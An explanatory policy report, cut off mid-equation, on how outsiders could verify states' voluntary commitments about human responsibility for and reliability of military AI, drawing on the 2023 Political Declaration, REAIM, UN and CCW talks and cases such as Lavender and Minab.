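# Verifying voluntary commitments on the military use and reliability of AI

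## What states and companies have promised, and what verification means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images, to suggest targets and courses of action to commanders and, in some cases, to guide weapons. Since 2023 several dozen governments have made public promises about how they will use it. These commitments are voluntary in the sense that no court enforces them, though a government that breaks one may face political consequences. Most promise that identifiable people will answer for what military AI does and that the systems will work reliably. Companies that supply the technology have also made non-binding promises. Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party keeps its commitment. As of November 2026 nobody appears to operate a verification system for any of these promises.

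A promise in the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department promoted to other governments, shows why verification is difficult. The endorsing states hold that military AI should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Suppose an endorsing state flies AI-guided drones along its border. A neighbouring state can photograph the drones and listen to their radio traffic, but these observations won't establish whether an off switch exists, whether it still works when someone jams the radio link, or whether last month's software update disabled it. The state flying the drones knows the answers but has ordinary military reasons to keep them secret.

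### The 2023 Political Declaration

The Declaration fills two pages. An archive copy, AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), carries the date 9 November 2023. At its centre stand ten measures with the letters A to J. In shortened form, states should:

- A: make sure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles;
- B: take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of military AI within international law, above all international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict);
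- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons included;
- D: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias;
- E: ensure that personnel exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using the systems;
- F: use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can follow and audit;
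- G: train the people who use the systems or approve their use, so that they understand the limits, judge in context and resist automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily);
- H: give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them;
- I: test safety, security and effectiveness rigorously within those uses and over the whole life of the system, and make sure that systems which go on learning have not lost critical safety features;
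- J: put safeguards against failure in place, of which the off switch is one example.

All ten measures use the verb "should". The endorsing states say what they "will" do only in a closing list: implement the measures, make their endorsement public and "release appropriate information" about implementation. That last pledge is the nearest thing to verification in the Declaration, but it specifies no format, deadline or recipient, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. A ministry can keep the pledge by posting one paragraph on its website or by publishing test results for every system it fields. Measure F is similarly limited. Only the state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit the systems, so a perfectly auditable system may remain closed to everyone else.

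The definitions are also loose. Artificial intelligence "may be understood" as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. Autonomy may be understood as a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. The endorsers acknowledge a range of interpretations. If a rival complained about an untested targeting aid, an endorser could reply that the software is not AI, and the text would offer no way to settle the dispute.

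The Declaration had 47 endorsers by mid-November 2023, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). Four months later it had 54, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024). The two-day plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The count of 54 is now more than two and a half years old, so it is a poor guide to current membership.

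### The REAIM summits

Governments lead a parallel series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies, academics and civil society also attend. The 2023 summit in The Hague ended with a "Call to Action", the 2024 summit in Seoul with a "Blueprint for Action", and the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, with the REAIM "Pathways to Action".

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report, says that only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña signed the declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. More countries signed later, and an undated list on the website of the host government, *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has 45 names. The United States and China, the two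 largest military powers, are not on it, nor are Russia, India and Israel.

Around 60 nations, including the United States, had backed the earlier blueprint. Waldersee gives several reasons for the drop. Delegates said strained relations between the United States and its European allies made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but does not want to be the only one to accept them. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even in a non-binding document. If she is right, more precise commitments attract fewer signatures, even though verifiers need that precision. The drop alone does not prove this, since the strained transatlantic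 relations might have reduced the number of signatories whatever the document contained.

The Pathways are more concrete than the Declaration in places. The REAIM signatories hold that states and individuals, not machines, bear legal and ethical responsibility, and that software that advises commanders should support human judgement without replacing it. They call for audit trails and incident reports throughout a system's life, clear chains of command, and aids to later investigation such as digital forensics. They suggest that each country name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. In one paragraph, on testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), they recommend tying each system to the defined use cases for which it has passed its tests. They also admit that advances in AI may outpace the methods for assuring it.

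Even so, the document only "invites" states, industry and others to act, and many of its paragraphs open with "encourage", "consider" or "promote". Its confidence-building measures, which include sharing information and exploring possible visits, are voluntary and apply only where national security allows.

### What the United Nations has produced

Two separate discussions run under UN auspices, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons.

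The General Assembly began the general discussion with resolution 79/239. In autumn 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. North Korea and Russia voted against. The draft contained a request for the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons, and write a report. The report appeared in June 2025.

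In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/58, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). This time the United States voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. At the same sitting the Assembly adopted a text demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine against.

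The Geneva exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes proposals ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative rejected anything binding, and the participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful. The Korean Culture and Information Service (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that a third resolution in the series, again from South Korea and the Netherlands, passed in autumn 2026. Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 have so far yielded a report and a three-day meeting, neither of which obliges states to disclose anything.

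States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as those that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty's expert group then sent its final report to the November 2026 Review Conference. The report contained "elements for an instrument", as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) put it, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

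The Review Conference also left the question open. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed immediate negotiations on a rule book, but the effort failed (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but the CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*,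 2026).

Even a CCW instrument would leave out much of military AI. Klare notes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Software that proposes targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon under that definition, because it does not select and engage targets without human intervention. Promises about such software fall under the Declaration and the Pathways, neither of which is binding.

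A rival that wants to hold the United States to the 2023 Declaration's ten measures also cannot be sure that the present government still regards them as commitments. The United States gathered the endorsements for the Declaration, then voted against resolution 80/58, declined the Pathways and stayed away from the June exchange. In October 2026 it told the First Committee that the UN is the wrong place to debate superintelligence in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. None of these steps amounts to a withdrawal from the Declaration. The PressAfrik article also says the next REAIM summit will be in Nairobi in April 2027.

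### Models, weights and training

Checking a promise about an AI system requires knowing roughly what the system consists of. Most current AI is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as an aerial photograph, into an output, such as "tank, 93 per cent". The output depends on the input and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. These weights are set by training, in which a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch until the outputs are good enough. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of data and computing power.

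Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can turn a general image classifier into one that recognizes a particular kind of radar installation, at a small fraction of the original cost. Running a model means loading its weights onto a computer and applying them to new inputs. This doesn't change the weights unless the system was designed to keep learning while in use. The second part of measure I covers systems designed that way.

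A model's weights are stored as files, and anyone who holds the files can copy them exactly. Nobody writes the weights line by line, so an inspector can learn very little about how the model will behave by reading them. The model is only one part of a military system, alongside sensors, a display, ordinary software and rules about who may authorise what. Two systems with identical weights can still differ in the most important respect, which is whether the model's output goes to an officer or straight to a weapon.

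### What counts as verification

Verification has two established meanings. In software engineering, it means checking that a program behaves as its specification requires. In arms control, it means gathering, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. This is the UN's definition, which Mittelsteadt (2021) adopts in *AI Verification*, a paper on treaties from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A voluntary commitment creates no legal obligation and usually no right to inspect, but verifying one involves the same kind of judgement, which requires a statement of what the party promised, evidence of what it did, and a way to compare the two.

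TEVV covers the engineering checks that a developer or an armed force carries out on its own system, such as whether the classifier meets its target accuracy, whether it suits the mission, and whether the shutdown command works. For example, an army might run a drone's image classifier on ten thousand test pictures and record the errors. Verification starts when an outsider checks whether the army ran those tests on the version it now flies, whether the pictures resembled the places where it flies, and whether the record is complete. An outsider can correctly verify that an army ran a test even if the test was weak, and an army can do thorough TEVV without letting anyone verify it.

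Mittelsteadt quotes a standard for how good verification has to be from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense. If the other side exceeds the limits "in any militarily significant way", the verifying side should detect it in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses small violations.

Each part of that standard is harder to meet for military AI. One operator skipping a training course would breach measure G, but the breach would hardly be militarily significant. A whole air force dropping human approval for strikes would be significant, yet it could require only a changed setting in software already on every aircraft. Missile silos take months to dig and are visible to satellites, whereas a new setting can spread through a fleet as fast as a software update. That may leave almost no time to respond.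 It is also unclear what the response would be, since the obvious one, dropping human approval on one's own side too, is the outcome the promise was meant to prevent.

Mittelsteadt names three obstacles to inspecting AI. Machine learning produces software that even talented engineers cannot decipher. The software leaves no visible marks, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether a person or a program controls a given function. Competition also gives states and companies a strong reason to hide which systems contain AI. Mittelsteadt assumes that an actor with enough will and money could fool most of the methods he proposes.

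For that reason he adds a weaker aim, to discourage breaches by leaving a potential cheat unsure of getting away with it. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a government gains 1 from a breach that stays hidden and suffers a net loss of 4 from one that a rival exposes. It does better to keep its promise if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in five, the point at which the expected loss (0.2 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1). Even patchy verification might well create a chance that high. But the threshold depends on the penalty, which for a non-binding promise is mostly embarrassment. If the loss from exposure is only 1, the chance has to exceed one in two. Voluntary commitments therefore need better detection than treaties do to deter the same breach, although the detection they come with tends to be worse.

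### Three kinds of claim

The Declaration's ten measures contain claims that require different kinds of evidence. Some concern procedure, such as whether a legal review took place. Others concern a system, such as whether its operators can switch it off, or a person's conduct, such as whether an operator used judgement. The table sorts the measures by what their wording mainly commits a state to.

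| Kind of claim | Measures | Evidence an outsider would need | Where the wording leaves nothing definite to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A, B, D, F, G, I | Dated legal reviews, test plans and results, training registers, each tied to a particular system and version | "Appropriate steps" (B) and "appropriate and rigorous testing" (I) set no minimum |
| System | H, J, and the part of I on safety features | A demonstration on the version in service, design documents, records of failures | "Appropriate safeguards" (J) fixes no time limit for a shutdown and no tolerable failure rate |
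| Conduct | C, E | Logs of what the operator saw, how long the decision took and what followed; orders; interviews | "Appropriate care" (E) and "effectively and appropriately" (C) give no observable threshold |

The sorting is rough. Training under measure G, for example, is a procedure, but its purpose is good judgement, which is conduct. Still, the sorting shows how much of the Declaration is about procedure. The clearest case is measure D, in which states promise to take steps against bias but do not promise unbiased systems. A rival who proved that a classifier was badly biased would therefore not yet have proved a breach.

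Claims that a procedure was followed are the easiest to support, because armies keep records anyway, but they also prove the least. A review file shows that lawyers looked at a weapon, but they may have been wrong or looked at an earlier version, and the file could have been forged afterwards.

An outsider who checks a claim about a system learns something about the machine itself, provided that the machine shown is the one in service. Outsiders also have the most developed ideas for checking claims of this kind. Mittelsteadt, for instance, considers only whether a system contains AI and which functions that AI could control. He leaves to others demonstrations of safety and rules on how thorough testing must be, which are close to the subjects of measures I and J.

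The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J). This wording is defensible, because a program that schedules lorries and one that aims interceptors at incoming missiles need different tests, and any single figure would be absurd for one of them. REAIM's Pathways make the same allowance by recommending requirements in proportion to benefits and risks. But if a state judges for itself what is proportionate, no one else can show that it judged wrongly. A government could address this by publishing its own standard for each class of system, such as a maximum shutdown time for armed drones, and letting others hold it to that figure. Neither document prevents or requires this.

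Measure H, on explicit and well-defined uses, is the closest to being checkable as written, especially alongside the REAIM recommendation to tie systems to the use cases for which they passed their tests. Suppose a navy announced that it had tested a classifier for recognising ships at sea, and wreckage later showed that the same software was used to identify vehicles in a town. A rival could point to the discrepancy without settling what "appropriate" means. But the Declaration does not oblige states to publish their systems' uses, so the rival might have no stated use to compare with the evidence.

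Conduct is the hardest to check, because so much of the evidence is in someone's head. When an officer approves a target proposed by the software, a log records the officer's name and the time. If the approval came four seconds after the proposal, an outsider might suspect that the officer didn't consider the decision, and the officer might answer that the target had been under watch for an hour, but the log would be consistent with both accounts.

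## Human responsibility: what evidence could show that people decide and answer

A government that says people remain responsible for its military AI may be making any of four claims:

- Accountability: an identifiable person answers for what the system does.
- Approval: a person approves each use of force before it happens.
- Judgement: the person who approves has enough time, information and authority to decide otherwise.
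- Stopping: a person can halt the system soon enough to prevent harm.

Answering for an attack, approving it, being able to stop it and judging whether it should happen are separate things, even when the weapon uses no AI. An officer who orders a minefield answers for it, but nobody approves the individual explosions or can call one off. The crew of an air-defence gun in automatic mode can switch it off but does not approve each shot. A clerk ordered to stamp every name on a target list approves each strike without judging whether it should happen.

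Human responsibility is the promise that identifiable people make the decisions and answer for them. It covers accountability and approval. Human control is a person's practical ability to understand, direct and stop a system in time, and both judgement and stopping depend on it. A state can keep its paperwork on responsibility in order while its operators lose control, so evidence of one shouldn't count as evidence of the other.

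### The wording states use

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a formula that dates from 2012. Because this requirement applies to design, a weapon with a clear display and a working veto button could satisfy it even if a commander has told the operators never to use the veto. Another clause covers conduct and requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to do so with "appropriate care", according to the summary by the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

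The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgement suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had carried the clause over from the 2012 version and missed the chance to clarify it.

Even writers who defend US policy disagree about what the clause means. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene in it and override it, which covers both judgement and stopping. A War on the Rocks article locates accountability in the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon, and rejects talk of a human "in the loop" because even existing conventional weapons lack continuous human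 oversight. On the second reading, a weapon that nobody can recall after launch could presumably comply. To check American compliance, a rival would first have to find out which reading the Pentagon applies.

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase humanitarian campaigners prefer. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe it as the principle behind calls for a ban or for strict human-in-the-loop rules. According to Just Security, the "loop" terms roughly match the Pentagon's own categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, who must act before it fires, and an operator-supervised one has a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such labels don't describe how systems behave. A loitering munition, a drone that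 circles until it finds a target and crashes into it, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission, so "human in the loop" can describe only the weapon's setting at a given time.

Allies also word their policies differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so a joint strike might meet one partner's wording but not another's.

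The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, and concludes that this would need a new definition.

The definition may be changing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The last confirmed text is dated 25 January 2023. If the directive were revised every year, outsiders would also have to establish which version applied on the day of a given strike.

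In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the passage, humans initiate actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, because the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions only in future systems. But the newest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders have no text from which to learn when the practice changes.

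### Records for each claim

Accountability begins with an order that names the commander who authorised a system for a mission and sets the rules for its use. Such orders are routine and prove little until something goes wrong. The useful records are then an investigation, its findings, and a penalty or the reason for not imposing one. A state that has never published an investigation can show only whom it put in charge. The United States has withheld even the paperwork that comes before an investigation. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through Directive 3000.09's review of lethal autonomous systems.

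The natural record of approval is a log of the time, the operator's account, the software version, the recommendation and the decision. The log does not prove who was using the account. More seriously, a list of approved strikes cannot show that there were no unapproved ones. An outsider would have to compare it with a separate count, such as munitions fired. If a unit fired 500 munitions and logged approvals for 480, it would have to explain the other 20.

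Showing that an operator exercised judgement requires several kinds of record. The interface design shows whether the operator saw the original imagery or only a label and a confidence score. Training records show that the operator attended a course on the system's limits, but not what the operator remembered under stress. Records of rejected recommendations show that operators could refuse. The operator also needs real authority to refuse, which is easy to overlook. Even with plenty of time and good imagery, an operator has no real choice if refusing a target ends a career. A written right to refuse would help show this authority, and the later service record of someone who used it could show whether refusing harmed their career.

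The best evidence that operators can stop a weapon is a timed drill on the version in service, with the radio link degraded as it would be in combat, together with reports of real strikes that operators aborted. The stop command must arrive before the weapon reaches its target, so an eight-second delay is too long when the weapon is five seconds away. A successful drill shows only that the command worked on that occasion. How many drills would justify confidence in the next one is a question for test statistics.

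A draft law before the US Congress would make some of these records compulsory. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require systems to have operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data for the controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

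This comes much closer to being checkable than the directive does. However, the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final version of the bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared, and the summary of the Senate text includes nothing that would give other countries access to the records. The Pentagon office that would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

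### An approval log, read closely

Suppose a targeting cell's log shows that a single account approved 180 recommendations in one hour, spending 20 seconds on each and rejecting none. Since 180 reviews of 20 seconds take exactly one hour, the operator never paused.

If the log is genuine and complete, it proves that someone using that account approved 180 recommendations, and when. That supports the approval claim and gives an investigator a name to start from. It doesn't show whether the person had time to exercise judgement, because the entries would look the same for very different decisions. Twenty seconds is ample to confirm that a radar track is an incoming rocket, and it may be enough for a final check of a list that six analysts have spent a week on. It is far too little to decide from scratch whether a man in a block of flats is a combatant and who else is at home.

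Whether the absence of rejections is damning depends on how often the software is wrong. If each recommendation is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance that all 180 are right is (1 − *p*)^180.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones to expect among 180 | Chance that none of the 180 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 84% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 2% | 3.6 | 2.6% |
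| 5% | 9 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 18 | about 1 in 170 million |

If the software errs once in a thousand times, even a perfect reviewer would usually have nothing to reject. At one error in twenty, a perfect reviewer would reject about nine, so a log with no rejections almost certainly means that the operator let errors through. An outsider therefore can't interpret the log without a separate source for the error rate, measured in conditions like those on the day. The figures in the table also depend on errors being independent. Errors often come in clusters, for example when a map is out of date, which makes an error-free hour more likely than the table shows for the same average rate.

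If the outsider does establish that errors got through, the cause could be automation bias, exhaustion or an order to keep up the pace. One way to learn more is to plant recommendations that are known to be wrong in an exercise and count how many the operator catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. An operator who approves 17 of 20 planted errors can no longer attribute a record with no rejections to the quality of the software. But operators who know that they are in an exercise may take more care than they would in their third week of night shifts.

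Planted errors are also harder to game than a rejection rate, because a ministry that knew outsiders were watching the rate could tell its operators to reject one recommendation in twenty at random.

The spread of review times would also help. An operator who spent a few seconds on most recommendations and several minutes on a handful was probably sorting easy cases from hard ones. If nearly every entry shows 20 seconds, it is more likely that the interface disables the button for 20 seconds and the operator pressed it as soon as it became active.

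The person identified in the approval log is the most junior one involved. Someone more senior decided that a single operator would handle 180 recommendations in an hour, which limited how much judgement the operator could use. The evidence of that decision is in a staffing order or shift roster, so an investigator who read only the approval log would probably blame the person with the least control.

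### Target approval in Gaza

The 20 seconds in the example match a real allegation. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Abraham also reported that the system had an error rate of around 10 per cent. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each proposed target independently.

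The testimony deserves some weight because the officers described their own work and had little to gain from this account. Still, they were anonymous, the 20-second figure may not be typical of other operators, and neither side has published logs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender among deployed military systems in their survey of public data but give no approval times, so the listing doesn't corroborate the 20-second figure. If both figures were accurate, 180 recommendations would contain about 18 errors, and a check on sex alone would miss every man the system had wrongly marked.

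In both accounts, a person approves each target, but the accounts differ over how much judgement that person exercises. The Israeli military holds the records that might settle this, such as the analysts' files and the design of their screens.

### The approval button and the school in Minab

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in September 2026. Military Times quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She offered expert opinion rather than measurements, but the invented log shows that her point about the button holds whatever the true approval times are.

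Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, raised a problem with the Senate draft's records of targeting logic. A small change in input can substantially change a statistical AI system's output, and it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A log might therefore preserve the data accurately without explaining the recommendation.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators have said that American forces probably fired it. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to help identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by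 the time of the hearing.

No public evidence shows that AI had a part in the strike. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter, so an old target file could have led to the same mistake without AI. The case is still discouraging for accountability, because members of the country's own legislature asked a factual question and had no public answer six months later, and a foreign government would have less standing to ask.

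Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the commission that the Pentagon should use after-action reviews to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets and whether their errors had contributed to civilian deaths. Such reviews compare recommendations with what was really there, so they could supply the error rate that an approval log lacks. But the Pentagon's ability to produce them seems to have shrunk. In May its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. As a modest remedy, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested adding AI involvement to the annual report on civilian casualties that the Pentagon must already send Congress.

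### Drones without an operator link

*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by Islamabad researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, describes two incidents in Ukraine that bear on whether people approve attacks and can stop them. According to a report that surfaced in June 2026, Ukrainian forces had sent out ten AI-controlled drones that found and attacked targets without a human in the loop, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Searchers found an Nvidia chip and cameras in the wreck but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

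The June account is weak evidence because it comes from a developer, who has an interest in making such drones sound capable, and Areej cites no independent confirmation. The July case rests on physical evidence, but one side in a war collected and interpreted it. An explosion could have destroyed an antenna, a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need one, and the cameras might have served only for navigation.

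If the drone really had no receiver of any kind, nobody could have stopped it after launch or approved its final choice of target. An outsider could reach this unusually definite conclusion by examining the wreck, without the Russian military's cooperation. Such an examination could refute a claim that an operator was able to intervene, but finding an antenna would not show that anyone was watching the screen.

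The missing antenna doesn't settle who is accountable. Someone launched the drone towards a city, and according to the War on the Rocks article, responsibility lies with that decision. This argument is persuasive for a weapon whose behaviour the launching officer could predict. It is less persuasive for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, which neither of these drones is known to have done. Areej argues that it is hard to locate responsibility for such a weapon among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it.

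### The US-China statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's account of the meeting covers this in one sentence, which does not define human control or include a way to check it.

Outsiders can use wreckage and witnesses to investigate an airstrike or a drone attack, but a software change in a nuclear command system leaves neither, and satellites can't detect it. An inspector could in principle trace a fire command through a weapon's subsystems to check whether it has to go through a person, but a state that allowed this would risk showing its rival how to disable its deterrent.

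Even if a state kept the promise, this would ensure only that a person gives the approval. Suppose warning software wrongly reports an attack and leaves a president ten minutes to respond. The president still decides, as promised, but does so based on the software's output. The Senate draft has a similar gap. According to the Arms Control Association, it would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

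The case for such a statement rests mostly on incentives. Neither leader gains from letting a machine, even his own, start a nuclear war, so neither has much reason to cheat, and the promise needs less checking than a limit that both sides would like to exceed. A public statement also gives officials something to cite when a general or a contractor proposes more automation, and it can be a starting point. In Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, three analysts from the Center for a New American Security urge both governments to bring in other nuclear powers and work out how to implement and verify the commitment. They note that France and the United Kingdom have already issued similar statements.

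A sceptic can argue that the statement changes nothing if incentives would have led both governments to keep people in charge anyway. To make a difference, it would have to restrain a government that feared a surprise attack might kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. That government would have a strong reason to automate and might well want to hide having done so. Governments behind these statements have also passed up a chance to reinforce them. The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted against the General Assembly's December 2025 text on human control of nuclear command systems, although they may have been objecting to other parts of the resolution.

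The sceptic is right that the statement is weak evidence. A military planner in either country would be taking a serious risk by assuming from one sentence that the other side's system still needed a human order. But the domestic argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the rival believing the statement. An official in Washington or Beijing who blocks an automation proposal by quoting the president's own words makes both countries safer, even if the other side never learns of it.

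## Reliability: what a test result can prove to an outsider

An outsider can't interpret an approval log without knowing the software's error rate, and one successful stop drill doesn't establish the stop command's failure rate. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its defined function without failure under stated conditions. Nobody can check the claim that "the system is reliable" until whoever makes it names the function, the conditions and the version of the system.

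Suppose an army claims that the image classifier its armed drones use to find mobile missile launchers is reliable. The classifier can fail by missing a launcher or by flagging another vehicle, such as a milk lorry, and a single accuracy figure can hide either fault. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Even if the army reports both kinds of error separately, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common launchers are where the classifier is used. Suppose it finds every launcher and wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in 1,000. On a road where one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, the operator will receive about ten wrong flags for every correct one. In a military depot where half the vehicles are launchers, the same error rates would make almost every flag correct.

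The version includes the model's weights, the sensor that feeds it and the threshold at which it flags an object. With a lower threshold, the system catches more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. A test result therefore applies only to the version the army tested, and a changed version, strictly speaking, needs new trials.

Measures H and I of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and the matching REAIM recommendation tie testing to a system's defined uses, but neither document calls for states to publish a version number or a tolerable failure rate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI, so a government has little reason to be more specific than it wants to be.

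An outsider could test only a much narrower claim. For example, the army could state that version 4.2 of its classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 when used in daylight over open farmland at heights of 500 to 2,000 metres.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the army runs *n* independent trials and none of them fails. As with the 180 approvals, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true chance of failure in each trial. A cautious outsider asks how large *p* could be before a clean run becomes implausible, and by convention draws the line at 5 per cent:

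(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

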